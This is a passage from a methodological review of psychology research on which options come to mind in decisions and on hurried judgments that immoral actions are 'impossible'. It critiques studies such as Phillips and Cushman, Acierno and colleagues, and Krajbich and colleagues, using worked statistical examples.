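Knowing the denominator also doesn't correct for false reports. Someone who remembered August as the 12-point month might have been more willing to say that it had come to mind. Suppose that every month came to mind for 40% of people, all of whom reported it. If the rate of false reports, *f* in the measurement equation, rose from 5% for the worst month to 15% for the best, reports would rise from 43% to 49% even though both months came to mind equally often. The measured effects are small enough that false reports are a serious possible explanation for them.

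### Thinking of the worst

A stronger test is to ask for something bad and see whether good options come to mind anyway. In Study 8, 387 people imagined that someone had offered to cook them dinner. Half named the meal they would most want, and half named the meal they would least want. People asked for their least-wanted meal were over six times as likely to report thinking of a meal they liked as the other group was to report thinking of one they disliked. They understood the task, since 76% of them chose the worst food they had considered, and 73% of the other group chose the best.

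Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the denominator is missing here too. If people know many more meals they like than dislike, liked meals will come to mind more often in any search. In Study 9, they therefore repeated the test with months, six of which had above-average values and six below. After the training, participants named either the best month or the worst. The odds of a good month coming to mind during the search for the worst were about 1.6 times the odds of a bad month coming to mind during the search for the best.

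That figure combines two rounds of data collection. The effect was large in the first round, which had 135 people, but small and not significant in the second, which had 260. Morris and colleagues report both rounds and call the result preliminary, which seems right.

If the pattern holds, it suggests that people can't simply reverse the direction of their search. A car buyer can look for cars above $20,000 or below it with equal ease, but someone looking for bad dinners keeps thinking of good ones. A driver whose friend asks for the worst way to get to the airport might still think of a taxi. This is evidence that good options come to mind even when they are useless, but not that bad options fail to come to mind. Participants who named a meal they would hate had to think of it first.

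### Sorting open answers

Most open answers, unlike months, need interpretation. *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces* (Mills and Phillips, 2023) develops a procedure for familiar categories such as zoo animals, jobs and vegetables. Their 2022 conference paper, *What comes to mind? Samples from relevance-based feature spaces*, describes the steps. The researchers asked 123 people to list ten members of each of ten categories. They then threw out answers that didn't belong and merged similar ones, so that "otter", "otters" and "sea otter" became one animal. They dropped furniture, clothing and breakfast foods because they couldn't decide which answers were the same, and that is probably even harder to decide for actions.

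They then kept every item that at least two people had listed. For zoo animals, they also added animals from the published lists of three American zoos, so the final 63 included some that nobody had mentioned. This partly remedies the missing denominator, because it allows a comparison between animals that came to mind and animals that could have but didn't. The same step added nothing in the other categories, so the comparison there is only between items mentioned often and items mentioned rarely.

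To describe each animal, the researchers asked 147 people how pairs of category members were alike or different. Any feature mentioned at least twice, such as being dangerous, became a dimension. The researchers also added features they expected to be irrelevant, such as having large feet for one's body size. Another 292 people rated how well each feature described each item, from 1 to 5, and the average ratings became the item's coordinates. Each zoo animal thus had coordinates on 30 dimensions, and the researchers could test which dimensions predicted whether an animal came to mind. For example, striking animals came to mind more often and quiet ones less often.

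Text embeddings can do a similar job without human raters. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Srinivasan and colleagues turned each action their participants wrote into a list of 384 numbers and measured the distances between these lists. First ideas tended to be more alike across people than later ones. But each person's later ideas were more alike across problems than their first ideas were. One participant, for example, started with ideas specific to each problem, but later wrote "do nothing" both for a friend with a trapped arm and for an unrelated problem.

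Dracheva and Phillips used embeddings to measure how far people moved from one idea to the next, including in the airport story. People mostly moved to a nearby idea and occasionally made a large jump. Larger jumps went with longer pauses, but this link was detectable only when the researchers multiplied the distances by 1,000 or more before taking logarithms, so it may depend on how they analysed the data.

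Embeddings save a lot of work, but a small distance between two texts doesn't make them the same option. "Borrow a car" and "steal a car" have similar wording but very different moral status. Automatic scores for value are even cruder. In Srinivasan and colleagues' data, a model's scores for positive wording correlated at only 0.28 with people's ratings of how good their own options were. For example, "cut her arm off" sounds terrible but might save the friend's life. Embeddings also don't supply the denominator, which is the number of actions a driver could take. They place a listed action among all the sentences a model could represent, and the number of sentences in a region doesn't measure the number of possible actions.

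### Value or relevant features?

Mills and Phillips used their feature spaces to challenge the idea that general value decides what comes to mind. They argue that people asked to think of crimes will think of murder before jaywalking, though jaywalking is far less bad. The zoo animals that came to mind also tended to be dangerous. On their account, people search a category along whichever features matter most for representing its members. Value is often one of those features, which would explain the results for dinners.

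To test this, they needed a measure of how much a feature matters that didn't come from the original lists. They gave 300 people 30 seconds at a time to list items with a particular feature, and scored each attempt by dividing one by the time each answer took and adding up the results. Three answers that took 2, 4 and 5 seconds would score 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.95. Features that made listing easy also tended to predict what came to mind (r = 0.61 over all seven categories, from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants).

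The 2023 paper extended this to a decision. According to Nautilus, participants imagined taking children who were frightened of large animals to a zoo, where they had time to see only one animal. Large, striking and dangerous animals came to mind first, and people then settled on something cute. This resembles Study 8 of Morris and colleagues, where the options that came to mind were also wrong for the occasion. But a lion is not obviously more valuable than a rabbit, so general value explains the zoo result less well.

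The two accounts are hard to separate with the existing data. In the months task, only points varied systematically, and they had an effect. Mills and Phillips can reasonably reply that 132 rounds of choosing by points made points a relevant feature of the months. But that makes their account very flexible, since almost any feature can become relevant after enough practice. A better test would use a category whose most striking members are bad, such as crimes. If people looking for the least serious crime keep thinking of murder, general value can't be the reason.

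The accounts could make opposite predictions about the stranded driver. Hijacking has a low general value, so it should rarely come to mind if value guides the search. If the relevant feature is getting to the airport quickly, hijacking could come to mind more often. Neither group has tested this, and the conference paper leaves the application to actions for future work.

### Options that nobody listed

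Suppose that 200 people list ways to get to the airport and nobody mentions hijacking. The natural estimate is that nobody would ever mention it, but an option that one person in a hundred mentions could easily be missing from 200 lists. If the true rate is q, the chance that n independent people all leave it out is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a count of zero is the one that makes this chance 5%:

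(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 200 lists, q could be as high as about 1.5%. The researcher would need about 3,000 lists to lower that limit to 0.1%.

This limit applies to how many people report an option, and the limit on how many think of it can be much higher. If people who think of hijacking report it only one time in twenty, zero mentions in 200 lists are compatible with 30% of people thinking of it.

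The rule of three deals with one option that the researcher already has in mind. Good–Turing estimation deals with all the unseen options together, including those that the researcher hasn't thought of either. Suppose that 200 people each give the first way to the airport that comes to mind:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Call a taxi | 120 |
| Phone a friend | 45 |
| Take public transport | 20 |
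| Hitch-hike | 8 |
| Rent a car | 3 |
| Sell the car for a ride | 1 |
| Ask the police for a lift | 1 |
| Run | 1 |
| Hijack a car | 1 |

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next person gives a new answer is the number of answers that only one person gave, divided by the number of people in the sample. Here that is 4/200, or 2%. If we took one person out of the sample at random, her answer would be missing from the other 199 only if nobody else had given it, which is true of four people in 200. The next person has about the same chance of giving an answer that isn't already in the sample.

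If participants write whole lists, the entries in one list aren't independent, but the same reasoning works if the researcher counts people instead of answers. If 200 lists contain 60 options that only one person mentioned, the next list should add about 60/200 = 0.3 new options. The researcher would therefore need roughly three more participants for each new option, and can decide whether that is worth the money.

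Both figures depend on how the researcher codes the answers. If the researcher merges "ask the police for a lift" with "hitch-hike", the estimate in the table drops to 1.5%. Deleting every answer that only one person gave, as Mills and Phillips did when they drew up their item lists, removes the data required for the estimate. That did no harm in their study, which had a different purpose, but it would be a mistake in a study of rare options. The estimate also applies only to more people from the same population doing the same task. It gives the chance of seeing a new option, but not how many options are still missing or what they are.

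### How often people list immoral actions

To test the claim that immoral actions seldom come to mind, a researcher would need to have people generate actions freely, have somebody rate those actions for immorality, and compare the result with the actions that were available. There is little direct evidence of this kind. The closest example is Study 3 by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which 102 people wrote eight options for each of eight problems and rated their own options for how rational, moral, normal and probable they were. The paper reports the rationality ratings, which fell as the list went on, and notes in a footnote that the other ratings showed similar patterns.

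So people judged the options they wrote down later to be less moral, on average. This could be because immoral options take longer to come to mind, or because people think of them early but write them down only after running out of respectable answers. The average doesn't show how many options people considered immoral, and people may judge their own ideas leniently.

Some of the scenarios in this research seem well suited to the question. Srinivasan and colleagues used one about a partner who needs medicine the couple can't afford, so stealing it is an obvious option, and Dracheva and Phillips used a similar one. Neither paper reports how many people mentioned theft. In *Risk preferences in option generation*, people rated their own options for risk, but a risky option isn't necessarily immoral. Psychologists' research on malevolent creativity may be more useful, though people in those studies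 are asked for harmful ideas, unlike a driver who wants to catch a flight.

Even a good count of the immoral options listed doesn't show how likely each was to come to mind, because that also depends on how many immoral and acceptable options were available. Suppose that 3% of listed actions are immoral, so that acceptable actions outnumber them by about 32 to 1. If the option space contains equal numbers of both, an immoral action is about 32 times less likely to come to mind than an acceptable one. If it contains ten acceptable actions for every immoral one, an immoral action is only about 3 times less likely to come to mind. Morality may not be the reason for the remaining difference, since immoral actions also tend to be risky, unusual and unhelpful.

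An experimenter could avoid both problems by copying the design of the months task. Participants would learn a dozen invented moves in a game, all equally useful and equally common, and then learn that some of the moves cheat another player. The experimenter would choose the cheating moves at random for each participant. If those moves then came to mind less often than the others in a new problem where they did no harm, morality would be the likely cause, provided that participants were equally willing to report both kinds of move.

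## Asking whether an action is possible, quickly and slowly

An experimenter can name the hijacking and ask whether it is possible, instead of waiting for someone to think of it. The answer is a possibility judgment, a yes or no about a described action in a described situation. The experimenter writes all the actions in advance, so the denominator is known and there are no open-ended answers to sort. Psychologists who use this method mostly want to know how the answers change when people have almost no time to think.

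### Writing the actions and having people rate them

*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* (Acierno, Mischel and Phillips, 2022) describes a version that others could repeat, and its materials, data and code are public. It used 12 vignettes, short stories about someone with a problem. In one, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class, where one child is allergic to nuts, and just before serving it she realises that it contains nuts. Each vignette came with 20 actions, four of each of five kinds, for 240 in all. The table gives one action of each kind for Emily, and one for the broken-down car from a blog post by Phillips (2017) about an earlier study.

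| Kind of action | Emily's cake | The broken-down car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Serve ice cream instead | Hail a taxi |
| Improbable | Discover a nut-free cake in the house | Fix the car by banging on it |
| Irrational | Postpone the party for a month | Sell the car for a ride |
| Immoral | Lie that the cake is nut-free | Sneak onto public transport |
| Impossible | Zap the nuts from the cake | Teleport to the airport |

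Such actions are hard to write. Emily can decide to serve ice cream but not to discover a cake, so someone who says "no" to the discovery may mean that it isn't an action at all. The immoral actions also vary a lot in how bad they are. For example, sneaking onto a bus is much less serious than hijacking a car.

To check the categories, Acierno and colleagues had 240 people each rate half the actions on a single question, such as how immoral or how improbable they were, using a five-point scale. Each action received about 27 ratings per question. The raters found the immoral actions clearly more immoral than any other kind, and the ordinary actions clearly the least abnormal.

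The other categories overlapped. Raters found the irrational actions more improbable than the ones written to be improbable. They found the immoral actions nearly as improbable as the improbable ones, and the difference was not significant (*p* = .070). So if people in a hurry call immoral actions impossible, they may be reacting to how unlikely the actions are rather than how wrong they are. The category labels can't separate these explanations, but the ratings can help. A researcher could predict each action's score from its immorality, improbability and irrationality together, or write pairs of equally unlikely actions where only one is wrong.

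### Running the task

A new group of 192 people judged whether the actions were possible. Another 584 judged whether the actions were moral. Each of these 584 answered the same one of five questions for every action. The questions included whether the action was morally acceptable and whether the person should do it. Everyone judged all 240 actions, which took about 15 minutes.

People were randomly assigned to a speeded or a reflective condition. In the speeded condition, they were told they had about one second per action, and the screen moved on 1,550 milliseconds after the action appeared. In the reflective condition, they were told to take their time, and the screen stayed up until they answered. The 1,550 milliseconds included reading time, so new actions should be only a few words long and about the same length in every category.

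Acierno and colleagues then dropped people who took less than 1,200 milliseconds on average in the reflective condition, or less than 800 in the speeded condition. They left answers slower than five seconds out of these averages. This removed 9 people from the possibility task and 71 from the morality tasks, 51 of them from the reflective condition. From everyone else, they deleted trials with no answer, about 4% of trials, and answers given in under 500 milliseconds, which is too short to read the action.

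The researchers score each action by the share of people who said "yes" to it, once for quick answers and once for slow ones. If 90% of people call an action possible after reflection and 60% do in a hurry, its score drops by 30 points. Differences in the drop between kinds of action are important because a general tendency to press "no" when hurried should lower the scores of every kind, whereas a moral constraint should mainly lower those of immoral actions.

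### What people call impossible in a hurry

The method comes from the first of three studies by Phillips and Cushman, who used 144 actions and a time limit of 1,500 milliseconds. Time pressure hardly affected answers about ordinary actions, but it raised the share of "impossible" answers for immoral and irrational actions from a low level to almost 40%. According to Phillips, the increase was larger for immoral actions than for irrational ones.

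The other two studies tested how widely this applies. One replaced "possible" with other modal words, such as "could", "might" and "may", and found a similar pattern. The other looked at judgments that seem to depend on what else a person could have done, such as whether they were forced to act. For example, whether Josh was forced to sneak onto a bus depends on what other ways he had of getting to the airport. Phillips and Cushman concluded that people base such judgments on their quick sense of what is possible, even though they would describe the possibilities differently after reflection.

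Acierno and colleagues found the same effect with their 240 actions. Time pressure made people more likely to call immoral and irrational actions impossible, and the size of the change differed reliably between kinds of action. But hurried people were slightly more likely to call physically impossible actions possible, which a general habit of answering "no" can't explain.

But adults in this study called immoral actions impossible more than 25% of the time even when asked to deliberate, as Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) point out in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*. Reporting only the hurried figure would exaggerate the effect of hurrying, which is the difference between the two conditions. A good part of the hurried figure may be unrelated to time pressure.

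Watkins and Brandt (2019) independently replicated Phillips and Cushman's finding in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, which means that reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers had results. Hurried people again tended to call immoral actions impossible. The effect varied with how immoral the action was, for instance between killing a person and torturing a child, so researchers shouldn't treat "immoral" as a single category. An online atlas of replications lists this as the only replication of Phillips and Cushman and records it as successful.

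Watkins and Brandt also predicted that a war setting would change which killings people treat as impossible, because in war it is permissible to kill combatants but not non-combatants. The setting didn't have the effect they expected. Perhaps hurried judgments depend on how wrong an action usually is and ignore the present situation, much as general value is supposed to guide option generation. But participants may not have accepted that killing a combatant is permissible, or may not have had time to apply the rules of war. The result is a problem for any account in which quick judgments closely follow the moral rules of the situation, but it doesn't show which rules they follow instead.

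### Quick answers from people who had plenty of time

People in the reflective condition didn't always reflect, so Acierno and colleagues sorted answers by speed instead of by condition. Any answer given in under 1,550 milliseconds counted as fast, even if the person had unlimited time.

This makes the labels more accurate, but it weakens the experiment. People were randomly assigned to conditions, so the two groups should have been alike apart from the time pressure and the instructions. But the speed of their answers wasn't random. People answer quickly when something seems obvious to them, so moving the quick answers out of a condition leaves it with the answers of people who hesitated.

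Suppose that 100 people in the reflective condition judge whether Emily could lie about the cake. Forty answer within 1,550 milliseconds, and 4 of them say it is impossible. The other 60 take longer, and 18 of them say it is impossible. Overall, 22% say "impossible". If the researcher keeps only the slow answers, the figure rises to 30%, although no one's answer has changed. Dropping the quick answers makes the effect of time pressure look smaller here, but it would make the effect look larger if the quick answers had mostly been "impossible".

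The authors checked their results with the original labels and report that the pattern was similar and every critical result stayed significant. This is reassuring about the fast answers, which in the check all came from people under time pressure. However, the check still excluded the quick answers from the reflective condition, so in the example it would again give 30%, not 22%. The stricter test keeps every answer, including the careless ones, in its randomly assigned condition. That would probably shrink the measured effect, since some "reflective" answers weren't reflective, but any remaining difference would be due to the conditions. A new study could avoid the problem by hiding the answer buttons for the first few seconds.

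### Comparing judgments action by action

To test whether two questions measure the same thing, Acierno and colleagues used item-wise correlation, a method from Phillips and Cushman. Average scores can't show this, because people might say "yes" to 20% of actions both when asked what is acceptable and when asked what should be done, but choose different actions each time. For each action, Acierno and colleagues calculated the share of people who called it acceptable and the share who said it should be done, then correlated the two shares across actions. A correlation near 1 means that actions with a high share on one question also have a high share on the other. The researchers calculated this correlation for all ten pairs of the five moral questions and averaged the results.

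| Actions compared | Quick answers | Slow answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 240 | 0.970 | 0.885 |
| The 48 immoral ones | 0.829 | 0.226 |

The figures for all 240 actions are high at either speed, partly because ordinary actions score well on every moral question and immoral ones score badly. The immoral actions alone are more informative. When people answer quickly, they seem to give much the same answer whichever moral question they are asked. After reflection, they distinguish between what is acceptable and what someone should do. The researchers take this as evidence that people start from a common default judgment and form different ones with more thought.

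Some of the drop from 0.83 to 0.23 could be a product of the statistics. A correlation needs actions that differ from one another, and it needs enough answers to measure the differences. If reflective people say "no" to nearly every immoral action, all the shares will lie close to zero, and the small differences between them will be mostly chance. Measurement error reduces a correlation by a known amount:

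observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the first question × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the proportion of the variation between actions that is real rather than due to which people happened to answer. Going by the reported numbers, each moral question kept an average of about 42 people in the reflective condition and about 60 in the speeded one. Suppose that 40 people answer each question and 10% of answers are "yes". Chance then typically moves each action's share of "yes" answers by nearly 5 percentage points. If the true shares also differ by about 5 points, 53% of the variation is real, and two questions that people treated as the same would correlate at 0.53. If the true shares differed by 15 points, the same two questions would correlate at over 0.9.

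With these invented but reasonable figures, statistics alone would account for more than half of the drop, but not all of it. Correcting 0.23 for a reliability of 0.53 gives 0.43, still far below the corrected value of about 0.9 for quick answers. To find the real figures, a researcher could randomly split the people who answered the same question into two groups and correlate the groups' answers. Acierno and colleagues treat it as obvious that two such groups would agree closely. They surely would over all 240 actions, but their agreement on the 48 immoral ones needs checking.

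The authors argue that the drop is real because correlations fell most after reflection for the pairs that differ most in meaning, such as "acceptable" and "should". But restricted range could also produce this pattern. Hardly anyone who reflects will say that Emily *should* lie about the cake, so answers to that question have the least room to vary. The test of the difference between quick and slow answers also treats the ten pairs as independent, although each question appears in four of them, so the tiny *p*-value overstates the evidence.

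Hurrying might also raise the correlation for a reason unrelated to morality, because people may misread some actions. Someone skimming "sneak onto public transport" may take in only "public transport" and approve of it, whichever moral question she is answering. "Hijack a car" is harder to misread in this way. Actions that are easy to misread would get more approval on all five questions, which would make the five sets of answers more alike. Acierno and colleagues argue that time pressure can't simply be making people answer at random, because random answers would lower the correlations. Their argument doesn't rule out misreading, which affects some actions more than others.

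The researchers used the same method to connect morality with possibility. Quick possibility judgments correlated at 0.68 to 0.80 with quick moral judgments and at 0.53 to 0.71 with slow moral judgments. Within single kinds of action, 21 of 25 correlations were significant when the moral judgments were quick and 11 of 25 when they were slow. The researchers conclude that quick moral judgments draw on a default sense of what is possible. They start from the principle that people ought to do only what they can do, so an action that seems impossible should also seem like one nobody ought to do. But ordinary people may not accept that principle. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* reports experiments in which participants attributed moral duties to people whether or not those people could fulfil them. Even if the correlations are real, they may not arise from that reasoning.

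### What people take "possible" to mean

Someone who says that Emily can't lie about the cake may mean that she mustn't. English uses the same words for ability and permission, and "I can't leave the meeting" rarely means that the speaker is physically unable to leave. People in a hurry may be judging what is allowed, in which case their answers don't show anything unusual about what they think is possible.

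Phillips and Cushman's comparison of modal words does little to show whether people have a single default sense of possibility shaped by morality or interpret the words as being about permission when short of time. If only "possible" had produced the effect, the cause would probably be a quirk of that word. Other modal words produced it too, but "could" can also refer to permission, and "may" often does. When people were hurried, all their modal judgments became more closely correlated with judgments of what someone "ought" to do, which is consistent with both explanations.

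A better test uses a question that can't be about permission. Even without time pressure, children often deny that people could do immoral things. Pabla and colleagues asked 159 children aged four to seven about twelve events. Half the children heard "could someone" do it in real life, and half heard "has someone ever" done it. The immoral events were cheating in a game, breaking a plate on purpose, ripping someone's drawing and tripping someone. Whether anyone has ever tripped someone is a matter of fact, so if children who heard "could someone" were thinking of permission, those who heard "has someone ever" should have said "yes" more often.

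The wording made little difference overall. Under both wordings, children under five mostly denied that the immoral events could happen, and children from about six years and four months mostly accepted that they could. In a second experiment, 61 children aged five to seven heard that somebody claimed to have done each thing and judged whether the claim could be true. For immoral events, their answers were almost identical to those of children of the same age who had heard the "could someone" wording.

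Pabla and colleagues conclude that we can take children's denials at face value. But in the first experiment, the odds of a "yes" for immoral events were about 1.6 times as high with "has someone ever" as with "could someone", as we would expect if some children took "could" to mean "is allowed to". The difference just missed significance (*p* = .055), so a little of the effect may come from the wording. The denials are also odd because young children do cheat and trip each other. Pabla and colleagues suggest that the children didn't consult their memories when asked about people in general. If so, a "no" doesn't have to reflect a settled belief that the thing never happens.

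The children's results may not apply to adults who have only a second and a half to answer. Pabla and colleagues suspect that adults sometimes take the question to be about permission, since that would explain why they called immoral actions impossible in over a quarter of deliberate answers. The obvious next experiment would give adults the "has anyone ever" question under a deadline. If they denied in a hurry that anyone had ever lied about a cake, confusion with permission could not be the reason.

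"Possible" can also mean something like "sensible" or "to be expected", which would explain the effect for irrational actions. People might call it impossible for the driver to sell her car for a ride because nobody would do it, even though nobody forbids it. In *Explaining away the impossible*, German speakers read sentences one word at a time and judged whether each described something possible. They judged only 58% of the unpredictable but plausible sentences possible, compared with 84% for a separate group of 45 people who saw such sentences whole and without a time limit. The word-by-word readers called surprising things impossible about as often as Phillips and Cushman's hurried participants did with immoral actions, although the procedures are too different for an exact comparison. A study of immoral actions therefore needs to include equally surprising but harmless actions for comparison.

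### Judging an action and thinking of it

Even if everyone understood "possible" in the same way, the task would not measure option generation. The experimenter names each action and asks whether that action is possible, which sets *c* in the measurement equation to 1.

Linking quick judgments to option generation requires a further assumption. In their 2019 review, Phillips and colleagues propose that the same default sense of possibility serves many mental tasks, including deciding what to do. On this view, the actions people reject in a hurry are also the ones that don't come to mind when they make a decision. That is plausible, but the speeded task can't test it, because researchers who use the task to study option generation already assume it.

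Hurried people call immoral actions impossible almost 40% of the time, so they call them possible more than 60% of the time. This gives some reason to doubt the theory, because a filter that let through 60% of immoral actions could not by itself explain why hardly anyone lists them. Ordinary actions raise a similar problem, since people call nearly all of them possible but think of only a few. Defenders of the theory can reply that naming an action partly undoes the exclusion, so the hijacking would have been much less available to someone who had to think of it herself. But if so, we can infer little about the size of the effect in real decisions from its size in the speeded task.

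The task also asks participants to judge what other people, such as Emily or Josh, could do, and someone may find it easy to imagine a stranger stealing without considering theft herself. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips suggests that people may have one system that governs their own actions and their thinking about those close to them, and another that lets them anticipate bad behaviour from others. It isn't clear which system a story about a stranger would engage. Kouchaki, Smith and Savani (2018) came closer to studying people's own decisions in *Does Deciding Among Morally Relevant Options Feel Like Making a Choice?*, finding across eight studies that morality limits people's sense of having a choice. But a person can feel that she has no choice because she has considered the alternative and ruled it out.

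A researcher could test the connection by giving two groups the same vignettes. One group would write down what they would do and everything that came to mind before they decided. The other would judge quickly whether those actions, mixed with others that nobody had listed, were possible. If quick judgments measure what comes to mind, they should predict which immoral actions people list, and do so more accurately than reflective judgments or simple ratings of how good each idea is. The comparison has to stay within one kind of action, because ordinary actions such as taking a taxi will score higher than immoral ones such as hijacking on almost any measure. As with any listing task, people may also think of an immoral action and leave it out.

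## What response times and time pressure can show

The theory that people leave immoral actions out by default makes two predictions about time. A stranded driver should take longer to consider the hijacking than a taxi, because she has to bring the hijacking back in first. If a deadline stops her before she does that, the hijacking should be missing from her answer. Both predictions are reasonable, but researchers often reason in the other direction and infer a default exclusion from a slow or missing answer. That inference is much riskier, because other things also slow people down and cause them to omit options.

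An option may come to mind only with more time simply because it is unlikely. Suppose the driver has one idea per second, and each idea has a 30% chance of being the taxi and a 2% chance of being the hijacking. After five seconds, there is an 83% chance that she has thought of the taxi and a 10% chance that she has thought of the hijacking. After 30 seconds, the chances are nearly 100% and 45%. The extra time makes her almost five times as likely to think of the hijacking, even though nothing blocked either idea. A deadline in a listing task therefore can't show whether an option was excluded or just unlikely.

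Rarity matters less when the experimenter names the action and asks whether it is possible, but some judgments still take longer than others.

### One process, slow and fast

People who answer sooner make more mistakes, which psychologists call the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Evidence accumulation models explain it with a single process. In the drift-diffusion model, a person collects noisy evidence until the running total reaches one of two thresholds, +a for "yes" or −a for "no". The drift rate, v, is how strongly the evidence favours "yes" on average. If the total starts halfway between the thresholds and the noise has a standard size of 1,

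P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as va grows. With v and a both at 1, the person says "yes" 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. If the question gets harder and v drops to 0.5, she takes 0.92 units and says "yes" 73% of the time. If she becomes more cautious instead and a rises to 1.5, she takes 1.36 units and says "yes" 95% of the time. Her answers are slower in both cases, and in neither does she go through a second stage of thought. A researcher can tell the two cases apart because difficulty makes her answers less consistent and caution makes them more so, but the average time alone would not reveal which had happened.

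The drift-diffusion model works for everyday preferences as well as for judgments with a right answer. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value based decisions*, Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues measured how much each of 30 people valued a set of familiar foods, then had them choose between the foods in 150 pairs. People took longer when the two foods were closer in value, and drift-diffusion models described both the choices and the times well. Slower choices also went with more activity in parts of the hippocampus involved in retrieving memories. Even if a slow answer involves searching memory, though, the person may be recalling things about the two foods offered rather than thinking of new ones. A slow answer also isn't necessarily well considered, since patients with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas were much slower than healthy people and somewhat less consistent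 in their choices.

Drift-diffusion models also provide an unwelcome explanation for the speeded possibility experiments. A person facing a deadline must decide on less evidence, which amounts to lowering the decision threshold, a. Suppose the evidence that an ordinary action is possible is strong (v = 4) and the evidence that an immoral one is possible is weak (v = 0.5), perhaps because people are unsure what the question means.

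| Kind of action | "Impossible" without hurry (a = 1.5) | "Impossible" in a hurry (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 2% |
| Immoral | 18% | 38% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is close to what Phillips and Cushman found and arises without any default exclusion. As *a* shrinks, every rate moves towards 50%, so hurried people should also accept a few physically impossible actions, as they did in the later study by Acierno and colleagues.

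In this simple version of the model, if everyone had the same drift rate for an action and it favoured "possible", time pressure could never make most people call the action impossible. An immoral action that most people call possible when they have time to think, but impossible when rushed, would be evidence against this version. An average over dozens of actions can hide such reversals, so researchers should check each action separately.

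### Choices that are quick because they are easy

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, show how easily an experimenter can accidentally create a difference in response times. They asked 25 people to make 70 choices between a more selfish and a more generous way of dividing money with a stranger. Selfish choices took 2,822 milliseconds and generous ones 3,100, which might suggest that selfishness is instinctive and generosity takes thought.

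But the selfish option was often a much better deal, and people took it 64% of the time. Krajbich and colleagues estimated how much each person cared about the stranger's money and used this to work out how strongly that person preferred one division to the other. When preferences were equally strong, selfish and generous choices took about the same time. The people whose generous choices were slowest relative to their selfish ones were also seldom generous.

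Krajbich and colleagues then produced a similar illusion on purpose. In an existing dataset, 41 people had chosen between $25 now and a larger sum later, and the two kinds of choice took about equally long. The researchers dropped the trials in which waiting was more attractive to a typical person. In the remaining 140 of the 216 trials, people were about a tenth of a second faster when they chose the money now than when they chose to wait, a statistically significant difference.

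Their last experiment changed the payoffs instead. In a public-goods game, four people each decide how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among them. The 175 players made this decision at three levels of return.

| Return to each player per unit contributed | Faster half gave | Slower half gave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
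| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

The difference in the middle row could easily be due to chance. In the other two rows, selfish players were quicker when giving was expensive, and generous players were quicker when it was cheap. If generosity were instinctive, generous players should have been quicker at every price.

The same thing could happen with immoral actions. An experimenter may get quick rejections when asking about hijacking and slow ones when asking about sneaking onto a bus, and neither result would show much about immorality in general. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, attribute slow answers to conflict. In their first three studies, people who made middling decisions took longer than both the very selfish and the very cooperative. Making people feel more torn slowed them down and led to more middling decisions. Encouraging people to rely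 on intuition made them more cooperative but no less torn. So someone who takes three seconds to say that Emily could lie about the nuts in her cake may be wavering between two answers that came to mind at once.

In a reply to Krajbich and colleagues, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agree that a quick answer isn't necessarily intuitive, but argue that response times are still useful if the experimenter creates the conflict between possible answers. In one of their examples, Paul sounds like a doctor but belongs to a group made up almost entirely of nurses. People take about five seconds longer to answer "doctor" to such problems than when the description and the group agree. Because this compares two versions of a problem, nobody has to label either answer as instinctive. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that accumulation models can also explain the slowing.

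Their advice would improve a study of the driver. In one version, she could take a parked car that belongs to her brother, who wouldn't mind. In the other, the same car belongs to a stranger. If people took longer to call the action possible in the second version, ownership would be the cause. The researcher still wouldn't know whether people had first excluded the action or were undecided about it.

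Even a clear benefit from extra time doesn't show that people are thinking in a different way. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people make 60 choices between two stocks, guided by four experts whose past accuracy was shown. Some were told to decide intuitively and quickly, the rest to reflect and take their time. The second group took longer and chose the statistically better stock more often. But both groups used much the same mix of strategies, and the same model, in which people combine all the evidence in parallel, fit most people in each group best. Because participants were given both options, the study is good evidence about how people weigh options but not about how they think of them.

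### A quick "no"

A deadline can also change answers without affecting what people think. Some participants who run short of time may simply press "no". Suppose that people with plenty of time call 15% of immoral actions and 3% of ordinary ones impossible, and that a deadline turns 10% of all answers into an automatic "no". The other 90% of answers stay as they were, so the rates become

immoral: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23.5%

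ordinary: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 12.7%

A researcher who tested only immoral actions would see a rise of 8.5 percentage points and might attribute it to morality. Testing ordinary actions too would reveal the mistake, because their rate also rises, by 9.7 points. Their rise is slightly larger because more of the answers about them were "yes" to begin with.

An automatic "no" would have to replace 29% of answers to raise the rate of "no" answers about immoral actions from 15% to 40%. The rate for ordinary actions would then be about 32%. Phillips and Cushman found that hurrying hardly changed answers about ordinary actions, so an indiscriminate "no" can't explain their result.

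If hurried people have a more selective habit of pressing "no" whenever an action strikes them as bad, 29% of the answers about immoral actions could change and none of those about ordinary ones. Answers about irrational actions would also be affected, since selling a car for one ride is a bad idea too. These participants would be using the only button that fits to express disapproval before they had considered the question, rather than treating the hijacking as impossible.

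For that to happen, people must register that an action is bad before they have worked out whether it is possible. Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012) provide some indirect support in *The Importance of Moral Construal*. They showed 44 students 104 actions, such as recycling and shoplifting. Each student rated half the actions on how morally right or wrong it would be to do them, and the other half on how good or bad doing them would be for the student personally. The moral ratings took 3,595 milliseconds on average and the personal ones 3,877. The researchers randomly assigned each student's actions to the two kinds of rating, so the actions themselves can't explain the difference.

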